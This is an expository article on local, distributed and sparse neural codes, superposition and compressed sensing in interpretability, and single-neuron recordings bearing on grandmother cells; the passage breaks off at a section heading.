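# Local, distributed and sparse codes, compressed sensing, and their use in interpreting neural networks

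## Units, activations and features

A neural code is the relation between the things a brain or an artificial neural network deals with and the activity of its neurons. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether this code is local, with a single neuron standing for a single thing, or distributed, with each thing corresponding to a pattern over several neurons and each neuron taking part in several patterns. A sparse code, in which only a small share of the elements is active at any moment, lies between the two. Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, gives conditions under which one can reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Since 2022, researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, have used this mathematics to argue that artificial networks hold more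 features than they have neurons, and that an outside observer can recover those features.

### Units and layers

A unit is one neuron, biological or artificial, whose activity at a given moment is described by a single number. This is a simplification for biological neurons, which emit brief electrical pulses. Experimenters typically count the pulses in a window of 100 or 500 milliseconds, which discards their exact timing. For an artificial unit the number is exact, because the unit is one step in a calculation.

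Artificial units are arranged in layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a layer as a map that multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. Each unit is one coordinate. A common choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max{z, 0}, so positive numbers pass unchanged and negative numbers become zero. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5, the inputs (1, 1) give 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its activity is 0.5. The inputs (1, 2) give 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so its activity is 0. The negative bias acts as a threshold, so this unit is active only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.5.

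The activation vector h is the list of the activities of all m units in a layer at one moment. It is a point in activation space, an m-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples, and formally treats each feature as a function that assigns a number to every input. The number may be either 0 or 1, or it may vary by degree. The vector x lists the values of all n features for one input. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), x is a long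 list of zeros and ones, and a 1 at position 42 means that there is an elephant in the scene. The same paper notes that different fields have called the entries of x sources, factors of variation, latent variables and concepts.

There is no agreed definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) weighs three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of the two features "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding might detect a chemical regularity that no chemist has described. The third, which the paper leans towards, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. The paper concedes that this definition is slightly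 circular. It also makes the features of one network depend on the behaviour of a larger one that perhaps nobody has trained. The choice of definition matters because any claim that a network has more features than units presupposes a way of counting features.

The word "represents" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a network represents a feature if some procedure can estimate the feature's value from h better than a guess that ignores h. In the stronger sense, the network itself uses that information. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A researcher can look for a probe, here a weighted sum of the activities at the last token that exceeds some threshold whenever the subject is plural. But a probe may succeed because of a mere correlation. To show that the network uses the direction defined by the probe's weights, the researcher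 has to intervene, for instance by overwriting the activation vector's component along that direction with its value from a different sentence and measuring whether this changes the network's behaviour, such as its preference for "are" over "is".

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a scale of six claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that h is statistically related to the feature. The second is that a decoder of a stated kind (any procedure that estimates x from h) recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. The third is that one has found the feature's own pattern of activity, and the fourth is that a reconstruction of h can replace h without disturbing the rest of the network. The last two concern causes. The fifth is that an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the expected route,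 and the sixth is that an explanation in terms of features predicts cases it was not fitted to. Evidence for one claim need not support the next. The mathematics of sparse recovery mostly concerns the second and third claims, so it can be correct without showing what a network does with its features.

### Feature directions

The model that connects features to units is

h = Φx = x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + … + xₙφₙ.

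Here Φ is a matrix with m rows, one per unit, and n columns, one per feature. The column φᵢ is the feature direction of feature i, the pattern over units that the feature adds to the activation vector. Doubling the feature's value doubles the pattern, and two features active together produce the sum of their patterns.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the model with colours. Suppose that there are three features, the amounts of red, green and blue, and only two units. Let

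- red have the direction φ₁ = (1, 0),
- green the direction φ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), roughly (−0.5, 0.87),
- blue the direction φ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), roughly (−0.5, −0.87).

The three arrows have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Pure red, x = (1, 0, 0), gives h = (1, 0). Red and green together, x = (1, 1, 0), give h = (1 − 0.5, 0 + 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). Red, green and blue all change the first unit's activity, so that activity alone does not determine which colours are present.

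The formula is linear only from x to h. Elhage and colleagues stress that the step from an image to "contains a dog" is almost certainly nonlinear. They expect the step from x to h to be linear mainly because a unit in the next layer forms a weighted sum of the activities below it, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, whereas any other format would require further layers. Klindt and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They passed generated images of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of the two together through a vision network, and the sum of the first two activation vectors resembled the third. Over ten such examples, a small sample, this resemblance clearly exceeded the resemblance between the two single-object vectors (p < 10⁻⁵), while in the raw pixels it did not (p ≈ 0.88). They also point out that pure addition cannot distinguish "a blue triangle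 and a red square" from "a blue square and a red triangle", because the parts have the same sum. So h = Φx is an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested for each network.

### Overlap and orthogonality

To get a feature's value back out of h, the simplest method uses the dot product. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. Between feature directions it measures overlap. If all directions have length 1, then

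φ₁·h = x₁ + x₂(φ₁·φ₂) + x₃(φ₁·φ₃) + …

The first term is the desired value. The rest is interference, which is zero if φ₁ is orthogonal to the other directions. In the colour example, every pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2, which gives the following results.

| Features x (red, green, blue) | Activation vector h | Dot products with the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
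| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one colour present, the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero, so the answer is exact. Shi and colleagues point out that this holds at every brightness. With two colours present, the method identifies the right ones but halves their amounts. With all three present, the patterns cancel and h is the same as for no colour at all, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

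Interference can also be positive. Levine places five directions in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart and an overlap of about 0.31. When two neighbouring features are both active with value 1, the dot product of the activation vector with either feature's direction is about 1.31.

Orthogonal directions need not align with the units. Shi and colleagues start with two features that each have their own unit, then rotate both directions by 45°, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both features, so interpretability researchers would call it polysemantic. The directions remain orthogonal, and the dot product of the activations with each direction still gives that feature's value exactly. A layer can therefore have polysemantic units even when it has enough dimensions to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. The axes may also have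 no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying all word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside a language model) by any invertible matrix, then undoing the change in the next set of weights, would give an identical network with entirely different axes. A ReLU prevents such arbitrary changes of axes because it acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with units.

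When n exceeds m, n features cannot all have mutually orthogonal directions, because an m-dimensional space holds at most m such directions. If a weighted sum of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors equals zero, taking its dot product with any one of them eliminates every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m linearly independent vectors.

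Many more directions fit in a space if they only need to be almost orthogonal. Levine notes that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions whose pairwise overlaps all stay within it grows exponentially with the dimension m. The coherence of a set of directions of length 1 is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. For n directions in m dimensions, it cannot fall below √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), a classical bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues restate. The bound is 1/2 for three directions in a plane, so the colour triangle has the lowest possible coherence. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.03. A single overlap of that size does little harm, but small overlaps can add up when many features are active.

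### More directions than dimensions

A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums give activation vectors. If it has exactly m independent directions, it is a basis, and each h has exactly one set of weights. If it spans the space and has n directions, with n > m, it is overcomplete by a factor of n/m, and the weights are no longer unique. In the colour example, a dark red, x = (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon, x = (1, 2/3, 2/3), both give h = (1/3, 0). This happens because the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged.

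Requiring x to be sparse can make it unique again. If at most two colours are present and amounts are never negative, each h in the example has exactly one x, because the three arrows divide the plane into three wedges and every point off the arrows lies inside just one. However, the model then excludes salmon and white, which contain all three colours. If negative amounts are allowed, x is not unique even with at most two colours, because red equals minus green minus blue. Whether an overcomplete dictionary can keep features distinct therefore depends on assumptions about x as well as on the directions.

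### Three ways to measure a vector

Three measures of a vector's size recur in this mathematics:

- ‖x‖₀, the number of nonzero entries;
- ‖x‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries;
- ‖x‖₂, the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but their sums of absolute values are 1 and 2, and their counts of nonzero entries are 1 and 4. Length therefore doesn't distinguish a concentrated vector from a spread-out one, while the other two measures do. The same difference appears in the colour example when we look for an x that produces h = (1/3, 0) and allow negative amounts. The x with the smallest length is (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), in which every feature is active. The x with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1/3, 0, 0), the dark red. Methods that look for sparse answers therefore usually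 penalise ‖x‖₁ and keep the Euclidean length for measuring the error between h and its reconstruction.

### Letters

Let n be the number of features, m the number of units (or measurements), and k the largest number of features active at once, so that the feature vector x satisfies ‖x‖₀ ≤ k. The case of interest is k ≪ m ≪ n. The number of possible sets of active features is larger still. With 100 features and at most three active, there are 166,751 such sets, counting the empty one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses n, m and k in the same way, but most of the literature does not, and the same letter may have opposite meanings in two papers.

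| Source | Features | Units | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | no letter; S is the probability that a feature is zero |
| Klindt and colleagues | N | M | K |
| Shi and colleagues | d | m | k |
| Prieto and colleagues | d | m | no letter |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | k |
| Levine | m | n | k or s |

Many of these authors also write W for the Φ used above. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use "sparsity" to mean the count ‖x‖₀, which falls as a vector becomes sparser, while Elhage and colleagues use it to mean the probability S, which rises as a feature becomes sparser.

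Distinguishing features from units raises two questions. The first is whether the activity of a single neuron, in a brain or a machine, represents one feature, several, or nothing that anyone could name. The second is whether a decoder can still recover x from h when features do not have their own units, and what must be true of the features, their directions and the decoder for it to succeed.

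## Local, dense and sparse codes compared

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions of local codes (one unit per thing) and distributed codes (overlapping patterns over many units). These definitions do not specify how many units are active at once.

Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, classifies codes by their activity ratio a. For units that are either active or inactive, this is the fraction active at a given moment. A local code has the lowest possible ratio because only one unit is active at a time, like a keyboard with one key per letter. In a dense distributed code, about half the units are active on average, as in ASCII, the binary code in which computers store characters. A sparse distributed code uses several active units per item, but far fewer than half the population. Ratios above one half need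 no separate name because swapping active and inactive turns a ratio of 0.8 into 0.2 without losing information (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*).

### Three senses of "local"

Writers have used "local" in at least three senses. Hinton and colleagues call a code local if it has one unit for each thing. In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) defends a second sense, in which a unit is local if its activity has a meaning whatever the other units are doing. He quotes the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's 1995 statement that activity in local units "can be interpreted directly". Foldiak and Endres call units local if they are highly selective, each responding to a single significant item, though several units may respond to the same item.

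McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading fits the second sense but not the first. It has layers of units for strokes, for letters at particular positions, and for words. The unit for "t in first position" has a clear meaning on its own, but the word "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also active for many other words. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, conclude that the letter layer is local relative to letters and distributed relative to words. Roy agrees on how the model works but uses the word "local" differently, applying it to the letter layer without qualification because every unit there has a label.

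Other cases also separate the senses. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, consider two units with identical connections, which always respond together. If both respond only to one's grandmother, each is selective and interpretable, yet two units represent her. A unit that responds to only two pictures out of 10,000, a lighthouse and a violin, is extremely selective, but its activity alone does not reveal which of the two is present. A unit that responds to every daytime photograph is easy to interpret but hardly selective. Plaut and McClelland therefore use two separate dimensions: the share of units that a thing activates, and how unrelated the things that activate a unit are.

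Spratling and Johnson object that the second sense depends on vocabulary, since inventing a word for whatever a unit responds to turns a distributed code into a local one. This objection is fair if the new word merely abbreviates a list of stimuli, but weaker if the word also predicts how the unit will respond to untested stimuli. Spratling and Johnson also show that counting active units does not determine whether a code is local. A network with one unit per letter has one active unit when shown one letter and two when shown two, although the network has not changed. A strictly local code therefore satisfies the first two senses together, relative to a stated set of things.

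### How many patterns 100 units can form

With 100 binary units, a local code can represent 100 items. If exactly five units are active, the number of patterns is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96)/(5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520. If any number may be active, each unit doubles the count, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

| Code | Active units | Distinct patterns | Information per pattern | Active units that two different random patterns share, on average |
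|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 0 |
| Sparse | 5 | 75,287,520 | 26.2 bits | 0.25 |
| Dense | any number | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 100 bits | 25 |

Hinton and colleagues explain the differences by how much information a single unit conveys. A unit that is active with probability p carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, but about 0.29 bits at p = 0.05 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, because an observer can usually predict that a rarely active unit will be silent.

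Much of the dense code's capacity has no use, however. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, and 32 binary units can give every second its own pattern. Foldiak and Endres give a figure of about 40 neurons for the moments of a lifetime. Increasing the number of patterns from 100 to 75 million therefore matters a great deal, but a further increase to 10³⁰ adds patterns that a brain of any realistic size would never need.

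### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues also show that less precise units can produce a more precise code. Suppose that 100 binary units represent the position of one dot in a square. If each unit has its own cell in a 10 × 10 grid, a dot that moves straight across the square passes through 10 distinguishable positions. The accuracy of this local code grows only with the square root of the number of units.

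If each unit instead has a large circular zone, with the centres scattered at random and the zones overlapping, the scheme is called coarse coding. The pattern of active units changes every time the dot enters or leaves a zone. If the square has sides of length 1 and the zones have radius 0.2, the dot's path crosses every zone whose centre lies within 0.2 of it on either side, which is about 40 of the 100. Ignoring the edges of the square, the path crosses about 80 zone boundaries, which divide it into about 80 distinguishable positions. Around 13 units are active at any moment. Each indicates the dot's position less precisely than a grid cell would, but together they indicate it more precisely.

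With m units and zones of radius r in a space of d dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to m·r^(d−1). Doubling the radius in six dimensions thus multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. But if several dots are present at once and close together, they fall into the same zones and the pattern no longer separates them. Hinton and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a zone should be about as wide as the gap between dots present at the same time. Coarse coding therefore depends on having few things to represent at once. It also gives nearby dots similar effects on the rest of the network, which is useful only if nearby dots require similar responses.

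### Generalisation and damage

A distributed code can also generalise because similar patterns have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose units 1 to 5 represent a chimpanzee and units 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 represent a gorilla. Learning the fact adds 1 to the connection from each active unit to an output for "likes onions". The chimpanzee pattern now drives this output with a strength of 5 and the gorilla pattern with a strength of 3, although the network has learned nothing about gorillas directly. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans, which share units 1 to 3, dislike onions, the connections from those three units weaken. The output then depends mostly on units 4 and 5, which distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

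In a local code, the chimpanzee unit and the gorilla unit share no connections, so nothing learned about one transfers to the other unless the designer adds links between similar items. Földiák regards this as a serious defect. A system that makes fine distinctions never meets exactly the same situation twice, so without transfer it could never use its experience. Overlapping patterns allow transfer, but this helps only if the overlap reflects real similarity. Transfer between unrelated facts is interference, and a code that assigned patterns at random would generalise from chimpanzees to teapots as readily as to gorillas. Good generalisation depends on which patterns the code assigns to which items, and a low activity ratio does not guarantee it.

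Damage also affects local and distributed codes differently. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. When they removed one intermediate unit, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word. With one unit per word, the same damage would eliminate one word, causing errors in 5% of the tests, and leave the other 19 intact. They also added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Performance on the omitted words improved too, because all the words used the same connections. A local code can be made more robust by duplicating units. Földiák calculates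 that duplicating a unit that works 99% of the time raises reliability to 99.99%, provided that the two copies fail independently.

### Learning and readout

A local code is the easiest to read. To attach a response to an item, a network only has to strengthen the connections from that item's unit, which it can do in a single trial. Adding new items is harder. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, and a new concept that needs a unit connected to six particular units. The chance that such a unit exists is about one in a million. A distributed code needs no spare unit, because a new concept is a new pattern over the existing units.

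A dense code is harder to read. A single layer of output units computes weighted sums and compares them with thresholds, and for many assignments of responses to dense patterns, no weights and thresholds give the right response every time. A network with several layers can solve this problem, but Földiák points out that it learns slowly and needs many labelled examples. When the patterns are sparse, a single layer can handle a much larger share of the possible assignments.

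Arbitrary pairings, such as those between the spellings of words and their meanings, seem to call for a local code, since "cat" and "cot" look alike and mean unrelated things. Hinton and colleagues calculate that they do not. Suppose that each word activates u intermediate units, that w words share each of these units, and that each unit supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of its words. An element becomes active only if all u units support it. If a share p of all words contains the element, the probability that it becomes active wrongly is

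[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

For p = 0.01, w = 20 and u = 10, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, with only half as many intermediate units as words. For p = 0.1, it rises to 0.23. A distributed code can therefore support arbitrary pairings if each element of meaning is rare.

### Storage in associative memories

An associative memory stores pairs of patterns in its connections, so that the first pattern of a pair retrieves the second. It can hold more pairs when the patterns are sparse, and this capacity differs from the number of patterns its units can form. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, derived the capacity for several learning rules.

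The simplest learning rule for associating pairs of patterns is the Hebb rule, which strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together. If the output units are linear, a stored pattern retrieves its partner without interference only when its dot product with every other stored pattern is zero. Because firing rates cannot be negative, this requires that no two patterns share an active unit. If each pattern activates a fraction a of the input units, at most 1/a patterns can be stored this way, which is 2 for a = 1/2, 20 for a = 1/20 and 100 for a = 1/100.

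Output units with a threshold can ignore moderate disturbance, and the number of distinguishable patterns is then of the order of 1/a², or 4, 400 and 10,000 for the same three ratios. Rolls and Treves find similar growth for a memory whose connections are either on or off. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for large networks, and for the Hebb rule they hold only while the code is not too sparse. They are also estimates of the number of patterns, not the amount of information stored. As Földiák explains, the memory holds more sparse patterns because each one contains less information.

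Sparseness gives no storage advantage in one of the cases that Rolls and Treves examine. If the output units are linear and the learning rule also weakens connections from inputs that are firing below their average, the effective patterns have negative as well as positive entries. They can then be orthogonal while sharing active units, and the memory can hold as many patterns as it has inputs, whatever the activity ratio. With threshold units, sparse patterns have the advantage under this rule too, as they do in most of the combinations of learning rule and output unit that Rolls and Treves examine.

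### Several items at once and the binding problem

So far each pattern has stood alone. Suppose now that a scene contains a red triangle and a blue square, and that a network has four units, for red, blue, triangle and square. The four possible objects have the patterns

- red triangle (1, 0, 1, 0),
- blue square (0, 1, 0, 1),
- red square (1, 0, 0, 1),
- blue triangle (0, 1, 1, 0).

Each object activates half the units, so the code is dense relative to objects. The codes for the red triangle and the blue square add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those for the red square and the blue triangle. No decoder can recover the pairing from this sum, because it shows which properties are present but not which belong together. This limit of purely additive codes is the binding problem.

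A related difficulty arises even when only one object is present at a time. Suppose an output unit should respond to the red triangle and the blue square but not to the red square or the blue triangle. The weights for red and triangle must add up to more than the threshold, and so must those for blue and square, so all four weights together must exceed twice the threshold. But the weights for red and square must add up to no more than the threshold, and so must those for blue and triangle, so the same four weights must not exceed twice the threshold. No set of weights meets both conditions. Hinton and colleagues make both points with the coordinates of dots.

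Their remedy is to use conjunctive units, which respond to combinations of properties. A unit for "red triangle" and another for "blue square" solve both difficulties, but this approach needs many more units. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 units if each colour and each shape has its own, and 100 if each combination does. With six properties of ten values each, the numbers are 60 and a million. Overlapping conjunctive units, as in coarse coding, reduce the number needed. Another remedy is to give each role its own group of units, so that one group represents the animal that does the liking and another represents the thing it likes.

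A low activity ratio does not by itself solve the binding problem. If each of 100 colours and 100 shapes has its own unit, an object activates only 2 of the 200 units, a ratio of 1%, but swapping the colours of two objects still leaves the sum of their patterns unchanged. The ambiguity arises because two of the patterns have the same sum as two others.

Sparseness does help with another ambiguity. When several items are present and units are simply on or off, the active units may include the complete pattern of an item that is absent, which Földiák calls a "ghost". Suppose two items each activate five of 100 units, with no shared units. The ten active units contain 252 possible patterns of five, 250 of which belong to neither item. If all 75 million possible patterns of five represent items, all 250 are ghosts, and the active units don't reveal which two items are present. If only 10,000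 patterns chosen at random represent items, the expected number of ghosts is about 0.03. With ten items present, about 40 units are active and the expected number rises to about 87. In a dense code, each further item activates about half of the units that are still silent, so after ten items nearly all units are active and almost every pattern appears to be present. In a local code, ten different items activate ten units and there are no ghosts. A sparse code can thus represent several items at once, but only if it leaves most of its possible patterns unused.

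### Measuring sparseness

Real neurons have graded firing rates, so counting active units requires an arbitrary cut-off. A measure that Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced avoids this. For N rates r₁ to r_N it is

a = (Σrᵢ/N)² / (Σrᵢ²/N),

the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. Take four units with rates of 10, 4, 2 and 0 pulses per second. The mean is 4, and its square is 16. The squared rates are 100, 16, 4 and 0, with a mean of 30. So a = 16/30, or about 0.53. If a fraction f of the units fires at one common rate and the rest are silent, a equals f, so the measure extends the activity ratio. Low values mean a sparse code, and rates with an exponential distribution give 0.5. Doubling all the rates changes nothing, but a constant background does matter. Adding 2 to each of the four rates raises a to 36/50 = 0.72, so two studies of the same neurons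 can disagree if only one of them subtracts the background.

Kurtosis, another common measure, compares a distribution's peak and tails with those of a normal distribution. Foldiak and Endres doubt that it suits firing rates, which cannot be negative.

Applying the formula to the rates of many units responding to one stimulus gives population sparseness. Applying it to one unit's rates across many stimuli gives lifetime sparseness, which measures selectivity and is what experimenters obtain when they record one neuron at a time. The two can differ sharply. If one of four units fires at the same rate for every stimulus and the other three never fire, population sparseness is 0.25 for every stimulus, but the active unit has a lifetime value of 1 because it does not distinguish between stimuli. If instead all four units are silent for three stimuli and fire equally for a fourth, each unit has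 a lifetime value of 0.25, but the population value for the fourth stimulus is 1. For on/off units, the activity ratio averaged over stimuli always equals the ratio averaged over units, so an average can hide both extremes.

Sparse units are also different from sparse features. In the model h = Φx, a single active feature activates every unit if its direction has no zero entries, so x can be sparse while h is dense. When one of the two features is active, the 45° rotation described earlier raises the fraction of active units, a, from 0.5 to 1 without affecting what a linear decoder can recover. To account for this, Foldiak and Endres mention possibly defining a code's sparseness as the greatest sparseness that any invertible linear transformation of it can reach. Compressed sensing assumes that x is sparse but does not require h to be, so finding most units in a layer active is not evidence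 against its assumptions.

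## Grandmother cells and the evidence from brain recordings

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother, whatever she is wearing and whatever angle she is seen from. Neurons like this would give the brain a local code for complex things such as people and buildings.

### Gnostic units and Barlow's doctrine

Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, made the serious version of this proposal in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that neurons early in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles, and had proposed that later neurons combine the outputs of earlier ones. Konorski proposed that this hierarchy ends in "gnostic units", single neurons that each stand for a whole perception, such as a face. He also cited patients who had lost one kind of recognition through brain damage. Charles Gross and colleagues later found neurons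 that respond to faces in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. But most of these neurons respond to many faces, so none of those identifies an individual on its own.

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon erases a patient's concept of mother by removing the several thousand neurons that represent her, then moves on to grandmothers. The term later became shorthand for an absurd theory in which the death of one neuron would make someone forget their grandmother. Neither Konorski nor Lettvin held that theory, since both assumed that many neurons represent each thing.

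Horace Barlow's *Single units and sensation* (1972) defended a related thesis, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. According to Barlow, the higher sensory centres represent the input as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, and each of these neurons stands for something about as complex as what a word names. He called them cardinal cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890 as the seat of consciousness. A scene activates several cardinal cells, much as a sentence contains several words, so Barlow's code is local for the things a word can name but distributed for whole scenes. His thesis predicts that neurons at the top of the hierarchy respond rarely and that each neuron's responses can be interpreted on their own.

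### Recordings from epilepsy patients

The best evidence for such neurons in humans comes from patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons place electrodes in their brains for a week or two to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record individual neurons. Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is essential for remembering events.

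Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients in 21 sessions. They first showed about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and later showed three to eight views of each subject that had produced a response. Every picture appeared six times for one second, while the patient judged whether it contained a face. They counted a response only if it exceeded the average activity before the picture by five standard deviations and included at least two pulses.

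The recordings covered 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were clusters of neurons that the analysis could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One unit in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It produced an average of 4.85 pulses between 300 and 600 milliseconds after her picture appeared, and was nearly silent for most other pictures. It did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt.

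To test for such invariance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues varied how many pulses counted as a response. For each threshold, they plotted the share of Aniston pictures that drew a response against the share of other pictures that did. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture produces more pulses than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting half. For this unit the area was 1.00, whereas 99 randomly chosen groups of seven pictures gave areas around 0.5. By this test, 51 of the 132 responsive units were invariant: 38 for a person, six for a building, five for an animal and two for a kind of food.

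Shared visual features do not easily explain some of the responses. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a cluster in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", so the response matched what the patient believed the picture showed. However, only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively both to pictures of a person or object and to the corresponding name.

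Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The pictures showed only a tiny fraction of the people and things the patients knew, so finding a neuron's preferred person so quickly would be very unlikely if each neuron responded to only one.

Later recordings supported this caution. The next day, the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. A unit in another patient responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, two characters from *Star Wars*. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. When a concept cell responds to several things, those things are usually related. Calling the Aniston unit local because it stands for "actresses in *Friends*" is the relabelling that Spratling and Johnson criticised.

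### The sampling argument

If each neuron stands for exactly one of 20,000 things, and the neurons are evenly divided among them, a random neuron matches a random thing with probability 1/20,000. Testing 100 neurons on 100 things gives 10,000 pairs and an expected 10,000/20,000 = 0.5 matches. Having more neurons for each thing does not change this figure, because it depends only on how many things each neuron stands for.

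Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), applied this kind of reasoning to 1,425 units from 34 sessions, with an average of 88 pictures per session. The local code just described would predict about six hits among the roughly 125,000 pairs of units and pictures. They found an average of 7.9 responsive units per session, or about 270 in total. The pictures favoured people and places that the patients knew well, which might have more neurons than most things, but to explain the difference, that alone would have to raise the hit rate more than fortyfold.

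To estimate how selective the neurons are, Waydo and colleagues treat each neuron as either responding or not, and define its sparseness a as the fraction of things to which it responds. Before seeing data, they regard every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the neuron responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

p(a | s) = (S + 1) · [S!/(s!(S − s)!)] · aˢ(1 − a)^(S−s).

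If a neuron responds to s of S pictures, the mean estimate of its sparseness is (s + 1)/(S + 2). With 100 pictures, the estimate is about 2% for a neuron that responds to one picture and about 1% for a neuron that responds to none. Testing one neuron with 100 pictures therefore cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to one thing in 20,000 from a neuron that responds to one in 200.

So they pooled the neurons in each session, assuming that all have the same sparseness and respond independently. This gave a mean estimate of 0.54% with the threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with three. They concluded that the sparseness is most likely between 0.2% and 1%. With roughly a billion neurons in the region, a sparseness of 0.54% means that a typical thing activates about five million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

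Waydo and colleagues note that the neurons might instead signal that something is familiar or recent. In that case, each neuron might respond to only a few of the perhaps hundreds of things that this memory system is tracking. The estimated percentage would stay the same but apply to a much smaller set.

Waydo and colleagues checked the model against their recordings. With 42 units, 88 pictures and a sparseness of 0.54%, the model predicts that 15.9 units respond to 17.9 pictures between them. The recordings gave 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. They consider the agreement very good, but the model predicts about twice as many responsive units as they found. Each responsive unit must have responded to at least two pictures on average, compared with a predicted 1.3. This would be expected if some neurons are much less selective than others.

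### Two populations of neurons

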